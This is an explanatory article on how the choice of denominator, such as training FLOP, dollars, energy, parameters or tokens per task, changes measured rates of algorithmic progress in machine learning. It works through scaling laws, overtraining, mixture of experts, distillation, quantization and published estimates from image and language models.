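# How the choice of denominator changes measured rates of algorithmic progress in machine learning

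## What a rate of algorithmic progress measures

Machine learning systems have improved mainly because developers have spent more computation on building them and have learned to get more out of each unit of computation. Researchers call this growth in efficiency algorithmic progress, and they usually report it as one number, such as "three times a year". Forecasts of how fast AI will advance rely on that number, as do arguments about laws that regulate models by the computation used to build them. But estimates differ enormously. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, collects estimates whose error margins run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The spread comes partly from statistical noise and partly from researchers counting different things.

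A rate of algorithmic progress can measure how much less computation is needed to reach the same score on the same test. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set the record for sorting photographs into categories on ImageNet, a standard collection of images. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown later rebuilt a series of newer image classifiers from open-source code and counted the arithmetic each one needed during training to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less arithmetic than AlexNet. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) treats this result as one of the few early measurements of its kind in machine learning.

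Algorithmic progress is the decline over time in the resource needed to reach a fixed level of capability, with hardware quality held constant so that faster and cheaper chips don't affect the figure. Counting arithmetic operations meets this condition automatically, because old and new chips perform the same number of operations on the same calculation. Measurements in dollars have to be corrected for changes in hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but only by a factor of about three after removing the effects of competition between sellers and falling hardware prices. The word "algorithmic" is also a little narrow, because better training data reduces the computation needed too, so Epoch AI prefers "software progress".

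Every estimate compares the amounts of a resource needed to reach a fixed capability level at two dates. The resource is the denominator, as in capability per operation or per dollar. The measured rate also depends heavily on the capability level chosen, even with the same denominator. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes an analysis of image classifiers by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which the time for the required computation to halve differed about tenfold depending on the accuracy threshold. They got around this by fitting one statistical model across all thresholds, which needs a lot of data and assumes a particular mathematical relation between computation and performance.

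### What goes into a language model

Most of the recent estimates are for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model predicts text using numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. Large models have billions of parameters or more. The models process text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Researchers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications.

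Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into something useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Inference means running the finished model, and it uses computation every time someone asks a question.

An estimate of algorithmic progress can depend on which stages of development it includes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives rough costs of around $200 million for pretraining OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. With the techniques behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the same $2 million of post-training could deliver equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The gain is tenfold if only pretraining is counted,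 and about ninefold (202 divided by 22) if both stages are. Epoch AI adds that total development costs may not have fallen, because the experiments needed to find such techniques had grown.

### The scaling law

The relation between a model's size, its training data and its quality is regular enough to write down. Ho and colleagues start from a formula, known as a scaling law, that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

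L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error from limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these two errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find all the constants by fitting the formula to actual training runs.

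The computation follows from the same two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

The training compute C, in FLOP, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

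The two formulas together show how a gain can arise without a new kind of network. Many combinations of N and D have the same product, and so require the same compute, but give different losses. Ho and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of the largest models of the time, the split between parameters and data that Hoffmann's group recommended reaches a given loss with two to four times less compute than the split Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended earlier.

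The scaling law has no term for time. To account for algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, which grow exponentially over time even if the actual numbers stay fixed. A newer model then behaves like an older one with more parameters and more data. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, which is the physical training compute times the gain in efficiency since a reference year. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its two factors add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight.

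### Three ways to fix the level of capability

One option is to pick a value of the loss L on text the models did not train on, and find the compute each generation needed to reach it. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure on the ground that training a good predictor of text supplies most of the intelligence that later techniques harness. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured 13 of its models this way on one fixed dataset from its own codebase.

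Loss covers only pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The omission can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their overall capability scores as 127 and 149. A study that used loss to fix the performance level would have recorded almost no progress between them.

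A benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of questions or tasks, comes closer to what people want from a model. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its much later gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same amount of training compute. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Using the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores in other models, Epoch AI translates the difference into algorithmic progress of two to five times a year. Benchmarks become less useful over time, because developers tune their models for well-known tests, which raises scores more than underlying ability, and the best models soon approach full marks. Epoch AI guesses that tuning makes progress look only slightly faster than it is, since some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

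Composite indices are meant to stay useful longer than any one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks through item response theory, a method also used in school examinations, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model at the same time. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model can then be scored from any subset of the tests, so two models with few tests in common can still be placed on one scale. However, a single score merges abilities that advance separately. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. A study of how few resources developers need to reach a score of 164 therefore measures progress on a blend of skills, and the result might be different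 for programming or mathematics alone.

### Halving times, yearly rates and totals

Some authors report a halving time, which is how long the required resource takes to halve. Others report an annual factor, which is the multiple by which efficiency improves in a year. A halving time of h months gives an annual factor of 2^(12/h), because a year contains 12/h halvings.

| Halving time | Halvings in a year | Annual factor | Resource still needed after a year |
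| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 months | 0.75 | 1.7× | 59% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8× | 35% |
| 2 months | 6 | 64× | 1.6% |

The eight-month row is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, the source of the familiar "three times a year". The two-month row is close to the 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. That paper also gives a lower figure of 16 times a year, a halving time of about three months, by averaging the same data differently. Fast estimates look much further apart as annual factors than as halving times. Shortening the halving time from three months to two raises the annual factor from 16 to about 60, while shortening it from nine months to eight raises the factor only from 2.5 to 2.8.

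Comparing totals with yearly rates causes worse confusion, because a total gain depends on how many years it covers and a yearly rate does not. The AlexNet figure of 44 times looks close to MIRI's 60, but the 44 accumulated over seven years, which is about 1.7 times a year, or a halving time of 16 months. Larger totals can be more misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. Extending its results to much larger training runs gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, which Epoch AI calculates is only 2.23 times a year.

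Converting an efficiency gain into an annual rate is risky when the gain is measured over a short interval. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold reduction over twelve months gives a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million times a year. Epoch AI dismisses this rate as an obvious artefact, and doubts that the difference in compute reflects better methods at all.

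### Catching up and moving the frontier

The AlexNet case concerns a level of capability that a model had already reached. Catch-up progress is the fall in the resource needed to reach such a level again. To measure it, MIRI finds, for each level, the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them over time.

Algorithmic progress in the best available model is harder to measure. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier, the highest score of any model to date, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without such reasoning. These rates measure capability, and some of the rise comes from larger budgets. To isolate the contribution of better methods, one would have to know how much compute the old methods would need to match today's best model. Usually nobody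 has run that experiment, because it would mean spending a vast sum on outdated methods.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes between how many times more compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results and how many times less compute 2024 methods would need to match 2020 results. The two factors are equal if the newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If they save a larger proportion in large runs, the first factor is larger.

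Some techniques help almost entirely with catching up to existing capabilities. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the model it copied, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of more than thirty times if we exclude the compute used to train BERT, but it did not produce a model better than BERT. Likewise, a developer whose largest training run used 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but cannot expect it to yield greater capabilities from another run of that size.

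### Five denominators

Training FLOP, the most common denominator, counts the operations used to train a model. Dollars can mean the cost of training a model or the price of using it, and both depend on hardware prices as well as methods. Energy is the electricity consumed by training or inference. Inference tokens are the tokens a model uses to complete a task, and they have become important because reasoning models produce long reasoning before they answer. Parameters measure the size of the model, but researchers must choose between total and active parameters because a mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token.

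People often say capability "per watt" when they mean per unit of energy. A watt is a rate, one joule of energy per second. Chip makers quote operations per second per watt, which reduces to operations per joule because the seconds cancel. The distinction between power and energy affects which chip looks better. A chip that draws 500 watts and finishes a task in ten seconds uses 5,000 joules. Another that draws 1,000 watts and finishes in four seconds uses 4,000 joules, so it draws twice the power but uses less energy.

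Rates with different denominators can be similar by coincidence, so their agreement does not necessarily confirm any of them. The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. The first two measure training efficiency. The third is the threefold yearly gain from *The Price of Progress*, which measures the cost of running a model, and the post attributes it mostly to the distillation of large models into small ones.

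## Why one change in a model moves the five measures by different amounts

Simple arithmetic links the five denominators. The cost of a training run is the amount of computation divided by the amount that a dollar buys:

training dollars = training FLOP ÷ FLOP per dollar

For a finished model, the price of one task depends on the number of tokens, the arithmetic per token, the cost of that arithmetic and the seller's margin:

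inference dollars per task = tokens per task × FLOP per token ÷ FLOP per dollar × markup

The markup is the price divided by the seller's cost, so a markup of 1 means selling at cost. Energy has the same form without the markup:

energy per task = tokens per task × FLOP per token ÷ FLOP per joule

The size of the model enters through the arithmetic per token:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

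A finished model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process each token, a third of the 6N that training takes, because it only makes predictions. This estimate is least accurate for small models that read long texts, where the attention mechanism, which compares each token with the others, adds arithmetic that the parameter count doesn't capture. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying 2N by a factor that shrinks towards 1 as the model grows.

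### What the formulas leave out

The formulas are exact only if a chip spends all its time on arithmetic. Usually it doesn't, because it also has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with the simplest case, a model on a single chip answering short prompts. The chip time for each token is the longer of a memory time and an arithmetic time:

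chip-seconds per token = max( p × N ÷ (b × B), 2 × N ÷ C )

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the number of requests the chip handles together. B is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory each second, and C is the number of operations it can perform each second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reads about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. For a model with 30 billion two-byte parameters, reading the parameters takes 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip is therefore calculating about 0.3% of the time. Requests in a batch share one reading of the parameters, so a batch of about 300 keeps the chip fully busy.

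Larger systems also lose time to communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, if networks had no fixed delays, a provider could make a model four times faster for each doubling of the cost per token by adding chips. The delays limit this speedup. In a simplified version of the paper's economic model, running a large system at its highest possible speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as running it at the lowest cost. Two sellers can therefore charge different prices for the same arithmetic because one runs the model faster.

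Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that it achieves. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) cites figures of 40–60% for training and as little as 1% for inference. Inference utilization can be this low because the model writes its answer one token at a time, whereas it processes the prompt all at once, at close to training levels. The paper compares a 70-billion-parameter model of the standard "Chinchilla" design, named after the model Hoffmann's group trained, with smaller models of equal quality. Over two trillion tokens of use, the standard design needs only 1.3% more total FLOP than the design that minimizes FLOP, but it costs 36% more than the design that minimizes dollars.

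Energy has a similar gap. A chip waiting for memory still draws power, as do the cooling system and the rest of the server. Quoted FLOP-per-joule figures assume a chip at full load, so the formula gives a lower bound on the energy for a task.

### A worked example

Suppose two models get the same score on a test, but the newer model runs on newer chips that perform 1.3 times as many operations per dollar and 1.4 times as many per joule. Utilization and markup are the same for both models. All the numbers here are invented.

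| Quantity | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training FLOP | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1× |
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 50 billion | 8× |
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2× |
| Inference FLOP per task | 8 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 | 1.6× |
| Dollars per task (older = 100) | 100 | 48 | 2.1× |
| Energy per task (older = 100) | 100 | 45 | 2.2× |

If the models came out a year apart, the last column gives annual factors. Depending on the denominator, someone could correctly report that efficiency rose eightfold, did not change or fell to a fifth. The gains measured in dollars and energy come partly from better chips. Dividing them by 1.3 and 1.4 respectively leaves the algorithmic part, which is 1.6 in both cases. The price could also change for commercial reasons. If the seller of the newer model cut its markup from 2 to 1, buyers would see the price fall by a factor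 of 4.2, with no further technical change.

If hardware, utilization and markup stay constant, the gains per inference dollar and per joule both equal the gain per parameter multiplied by the gain per token. For example, if parameters and tokens per task both halve, inference dollars and energy fall by three quarters. All five rates can therefore agree only if nothing improves. If dollars and energy are measured for training instead, the rates can agree only if training FLOP, active parameters and tokens per task all fall by the same factor.

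If a new method lets a model with half the parameters reach the same score, with the same amount of training data and the same number of tokens per task, then training FLOP, parameters, dollars and energy all halve. The fifth measure, tokens per task, doesn't change, so a study that uses it finds no progress.

### Overtraining

A developer spends compute on training once and on inference every time someone uses the model. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson consider 300 million users who each send one 1,000-token query a day, or about 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size takes about 3.5 trillion tokens, each requiring three times as much compute as an inference token, so training uses roughly a tenth as much compute as the year's inference. The developer can save compute overall by overtraining, which means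 training a smaller model on more data than would minimize training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimate the exchange rate between training and inference compute by putting the 6ND and 2N formulas into Hoffmann's scaling law. A developer can cut inference compute about fivefold, at the same loss, by using about 16 times more training compute. Capability per parameter, per inference dollar and per joule then all rise about fivefold, while capability per training FLOP falls to about a sixteenth and tokens per task don't change. An illustration in the same article has a worse rate, with 100 times more training compute for a tenfold saving in inference.

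Moderate overtraining takes much less extra training compute. Sardana and colleagues calculate the best design for a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects it to process 10^13 tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data saves 28% of total FLOP. The parameter count falls by a factor of 2.2, while training compute rises by a factor of only about 1.3.

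If both models in the invented pair use 10^25 FLOP, the 400-billion-parameter model can train on about 4 trillion tokens and the 50-billion-parameter model on about 33 trillion. Hoffmann's formula gives them almost the same loss, 1.86 and 1.85, so the eightfold gain per parameter would require no discovery, only a different split between parameters and data. The real gain would probably be somewhat smaller. When Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, the loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to shorter runs predicts.

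Developers have steadily moved toward training smaller models for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the sizes of published models with the Chinchilla-optimal sizes for their training compute, and finds that the ratio falls to about 0.58 of its value each year. This shift therefore accounts for up to a factor of 1.7 per year in measured progress per parameter.

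### Mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only one or a few of a set of blocks called experts, but the memory has to hold all of them. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) fits one scaling law to both ordinary "dense" models and mixtures of experts, using more than 280 trained models. Under this law, the best dense model for a training budget of 10^22 FLOP has 18.8 billion parameters. The best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters, trains on about 55% more tokens and reaches a lower loss. It therefore improves capability per training FLOP and per active parameter, and each token takes about a third less arithmetic at inference.

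Capability per total parameter usually gets worse, because a model with many experts has far more parameters than it uses at once. Ludziejewski and colleagues found an exception when they compared models with the same total of 1.1 billion parameters and the same training compute. The versions with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one, with 36% and 61% fewer FLOP per token, respectively. The dense model was already overtrained in this range, so it gained little from more data, while the mixtures could still learn from it.

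The choice between active and total parameters can matter more than the method under study. Ruiloba Portilla lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with 21 billion total and 3.6 billion active parameters, and gpt-oss-120b with 117 billion and 5.1 billion. The larger model scores higher with 5.6 times as many total parameters, but only 1.4 times as many active ones.

Mixtures of experts tend to save less in dollars and energy than in FLOP, because the chips holding different experts have to exchange data. Splitting the experts more finely lowers the loss for a given amount of memory but makes the chips exchange more data. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that the design with the fewest FLOP is therefore not the best one for a real cluster. Prices are consistent with this. Among models that anyone can download, *The Price of Progress* finds dense models cheapest at low accuracy and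 mixtures of experts increasingly competitive at higher accuracy. The comparison is weak evidence about the architecture itself, because the mixtures tend to be newer and have other improvements.

### Distillation

The training bill of a distilled model, the "student", has up to three parts, because training and running the larger "teacher" also takes compute:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

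N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each one trains on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's data to produce the targets, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a student model with 10 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens, using the outputs of a teacher model with 100 billion parameters that trained on 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Including the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs brings the total to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and including the teacher's training brings it to 6.3 × 10^24. The student therefore appears about 100 times more efficient when only its own training is counted than when all three are.

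Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training, with and without counting the compute used to train the teacher, for students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the teacher's training, ordinary training always produced a better model for the same total compute. When the teacher already existed, distillation produced a better model up to a compute threshold that rose with the size of the student. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training did as well, even if the teacher's outputs took no compute to generate. Distillation therefore gets a model closer to the limit of what its size allows it to learn with less compute, but doesn't raise that limit. Using a stronger teacher helps only up to a point, after which students get worse because they can't imitate it well.

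These results concern pretraining loss for one student at a time. When a teacher also serves customers or trains several students, how much of its compute to count toward each student is a matter of convention. Capability per training FLOP can therefore rise or fall with that choice, while the compute needed to run the student stays the same. Developers can also distill long reasoning into shorter reasoning, which improves capability per token too.

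### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers often train a model with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and then quantize it by rounding its parameters to 8 or 4 bits. The number of parameters and operations stays the same, so a FLOP count shows no gain, or a small loss if the rounding lowers the score. But each operation costs less, and Sardana and colleagues account for this by pricing inference operations separately.

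Much of the saving from lower precision comes from memory. In Erdil's formula, going from 16 to 4 bits cuts p, the number of bytes per parameter, to a quarter. The 30-billion-parameter model with one user then takes 4.5 milliseconds per token instead of 18, although its arithmetic hasn't changed. If the batch is large enough to keep the chip busy, the saving depends on whether the chip performs low-precision operations faster.

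Savings from low precision are easy to count twice because they depend on both suitable chips and methods that keep the model accurate. Suppose a new chip performs 1.3 times as many 16-bit operations per dollar as the old one, and runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Moving a 16-bit model from the old chip to the new one in 8-bit form cuts its cost by a factor of 2.6. A hardware analyst who compares the new chip's 8-bit speed with the old chip's 16-bit speed credits the full 2.6 to hardware. A software analyst who compares the two versions of the model on the new chip credits a factor of 2 to quantization. Multiplying the two estimates gives 5.2, twice the true saving. Measuring both chips in the same number format avoids the error. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some high estimates of algorithmic progress may include this kind of double-counting.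 It also notes that quantization can't go below one bit, so these savings can't continue indefinitely.

### Long reasoning at inference

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. For early reasoning models, the estimate was around ten times as much, based on a test of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and two mathematics tests. Capability per training FLOP rises because the extra reinforcement learning used little compute at the time, but capability per token falls.

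Ruiloba Portilla measured the trade-off between training and inference compute on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. The difference in inference FLOP is probably smaller. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as Chinchilla scaling implies, the models trained with a tenth of the compute have about a third of the parameters, so they use four to five times as much inference FLOP. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar range from earlier work, in which ten times more inference compute on a task is often worth three to ten times more pretraining.

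Long reasoning saves inference FLOP only if the model shrinks by a larger factor than its token count grows. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reports such a case in Llemma, a family of mathematics models, where the 7-billion-parameter version generated more text but came close to the accuracy of the 34-billion one with less total compute. Small models eventually stop improving as they generate more text, so larger ones are more accurate when the compute budget is high. In the paper's regression, the best model size grows tenfold when the budget grows about 15-fold.

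Dollar cost and FLOP can change in opposite directions here, because reasoning consists entirely of output tokens, which run at low utilization. Suppose that 500 tokens of each task in the invented example are prompt and the rest are output, and that utilization is 50% for prompts and 1% for output, the rates Sardana and colleagues use for their cost estimates. On identical chips, the newer model then costs about 10% more per task than the older one, even though it uses 1.6 times fewer FLOP. A provider with large batches would get more than 1% utilization on output, so its cost per task would reflect more of the FLOP saving.

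For a fixed score, each change affects capability per unit of the denominators as follows:

| Change | Training FLOP | Active parameters | Tokens per task | Inference dollars and energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtraining | Worse, down to about 1/16 | Better, up to about 5× | No change | Better, up to about 5× |
| Mixture of experts | Better | Better, but usually worse per total parameter | No change | Better, by less than the FLOP saving |
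| Distillation, existing teacher | Better, up to a threshold | Better | No change, or better if the student learns shorter reasoning | Better |
| Distillation, counting all of the teacher's compute for one student | Worse | Better | No change, or better if the student learns shorter reasoning | Better |
| Low precision | No change | No change in number, but fewer bytes | No change | Better |
| Long reasoning | Better, around 10× on some tests | Better | Worse | Better only if the model shrinks enough to pay for the extra output |

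## Records of past models: capability per training FLOP

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from records of existing models. Researchers collect each model's release date, score and training compute, then estimate how fast the compute used to reach a given score has fallen. This method doesn't require training large models, and it covers the systems that developers actually built. But developers improved their methods and raised their budgets during the same years, so the records mix the two effects. Forecasters still rely on these studies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) took the rate of efficiency progress in its model of self-accelerating AI research from them. Existing estimates of that rate differed by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input to the model.

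### Image classifiers

In their AlexNet study, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated training compute by multiplying three numbers: the FLOP per training image, the number of images in one pass through the training set (an epoch), and the number of epochs a network needed to match AlexNet. Matching meant that the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. The 44-fold saving by 2019 therefore has two parts, fewer epochs and less arithmetic per image. Hernandez and Brown list both for each network that set a new record:

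| Network | Year | Saving in epochs | Saving in arithmetic per image | Saving in training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

Running a network on an image takes a roughly fixed fraction of the compute needed to train on that image, so a network that needs less training compute per image needs less inference compute by about the same factor. EfficientNet-b0 was 44 times better than AlexNet per training FLOP but only about twice as good per inference FLOP. GoogLeNet needed less than a quarter of AlexNet's total training compute but 2.6 times as much compute per image. The comparison slightly understates the newer networks' efficiency, because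 they would score well above AlexNet if training continued.

OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, also reported that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times less inference compute after five years. Inference efficiency therefore doubled every 15 months, against 16 months for training, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the two might improve at similar rates. But the rates are similar only if one picks the best network for each denominator separately. The ShuffleNet in the table uses 5.5 times less compute per image than AlexNet, so the 18-fold figure presumably belongs to a smaller version. None of the record-setting networks comes close to both a 44-fold saving in training and an 18-fold saving in inference.

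The measured gains in FLOP and in dollars differed even more for a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50. Hernandez and Brown found that the training FLOP needed to reach it fell tenfold by 2019. Entrants to a public contest called DawnBench cut the cost of training to the same accuracy by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. The dollar figure includes the effects of cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of each chip.

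Small choices considerably changed the measured gain. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, but it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, fall more smoothly during training. This often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They counted only the final training run, so the 44-fold figure excludes the compute for the automated search through many designs that produced EfficientNet.

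Training efficiency may also have improved more slowly in image classification than in other areas. OpenAI reports that the training compute needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold over three years in machine translation, or about fourfold per year, and eightfold in one year in Go. However, each figure compares only two systems, and the pairs are not a random sample.

Hernandez and Brown then multiplied their efficiency gain by the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, and concluded that effective compute had risen 7.5 million times. This assumes that a saving at AlexNet's level of accuracy carries over to far larger runs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, explained that the measured gain depends heavily on the accuracy target. Early methods can reach an easy target with more compute, so better methods appear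 to add little. If the target is hard, early methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so better methods get nearly all the credit.

Erdil and Besiroglu fit one formula to 124 ImageNet models. In the formula, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, each of which grows with the physical amount and with the calendar year. Comparing the effect of one more year with the effect of more compute gives the rate of progress. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months (8-fold to 1.4-fold per year). They found no significant improvement in how efficiently the models used data.

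Erdil and Besiroglu left out later re-implementations of old networks, which Hernandez and Brown had relied on, because modern software libraries can improve an old design unnoticed. The remaining 124 models were too few to estimate the formula's coefficients reliably. In about 5% of simulated datasets, an unconstrained fit gave unrealistic values for the effect of data, so they added assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero.

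### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models in a 2024 study. They gathered more than 400 models with scores on three standard text collections, two of them from Wikipedia, and ran the tests themselves for 25 models. About 231 models had the perplexity score, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the method needs. For the main fit, they kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers with many variants would not dominate.

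The estimate starts from the scaling law, without the irreducible loss E, which the data could not pin down. Effective parameters and effective data grow as follows:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates to be found. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)

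The new constants are a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D. If N and D stay the same, the error from limited size shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and so does the error from limited data. Fitting the equation to the records gives values for α, β, a and b, and the growth rates follow by division. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two:

g_C = a/α + b/β

halving time = ln 2 ÷ g_C

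The published estimates are a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. They give growth rates of about 0.06 for effective parameters and 0.9 for effective data. These rates sum to 0.96, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median over many fits to resampled data.

Because α and β are so small, the result is sensitive to anything else that affects the loss. In the fit, loss is roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of compute, so doubling the compute lowers it by only about 3.4%. Any other change that lowers measured loss by 3% or 4% therefore looks like a doubling of efficiency. Newer models, for example, use more of the preceding text to predict each token, which lowers the loss. Ho and colleagues calculate that this effect could be 10–60% as large as the total effect of algorithmic progress. Longer context can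 reasonably be counted as an algorithmic improvement, but it is a different one from learning more per FLOP.

The split between parameters and data is unreliable. Taken literally, the estimates imply that almost all of the gain came from better use of data, but neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own. When one is high in a resampled fit, the other tends to be low, and only their combined effect on compute is stable. Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split. The method also cannot distinguish between newer models learning more from the same text and training on better text.

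Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and ranked them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months. They also checked the result without the scaling law by finding later models that matched a well-known one and fitting a line to their training compute. The halving time was 5.9 months for models that matched GPT-2, 6.9 for DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The estimate of about eight months lies within this range, but the choice of reference model changes the result by up to a factor of 2.5.

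The two published versions of the study have the same central estimate but very different uncertainty. The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version that Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, although a 90% interval would be narrower if nothing else had changed. Epoch AI attributes the wider interval to updated data. As an annual factor, the plausible range widened from 1.8–6.3 to 1.5–64. People who quote "three times a year" usually leave out this range.

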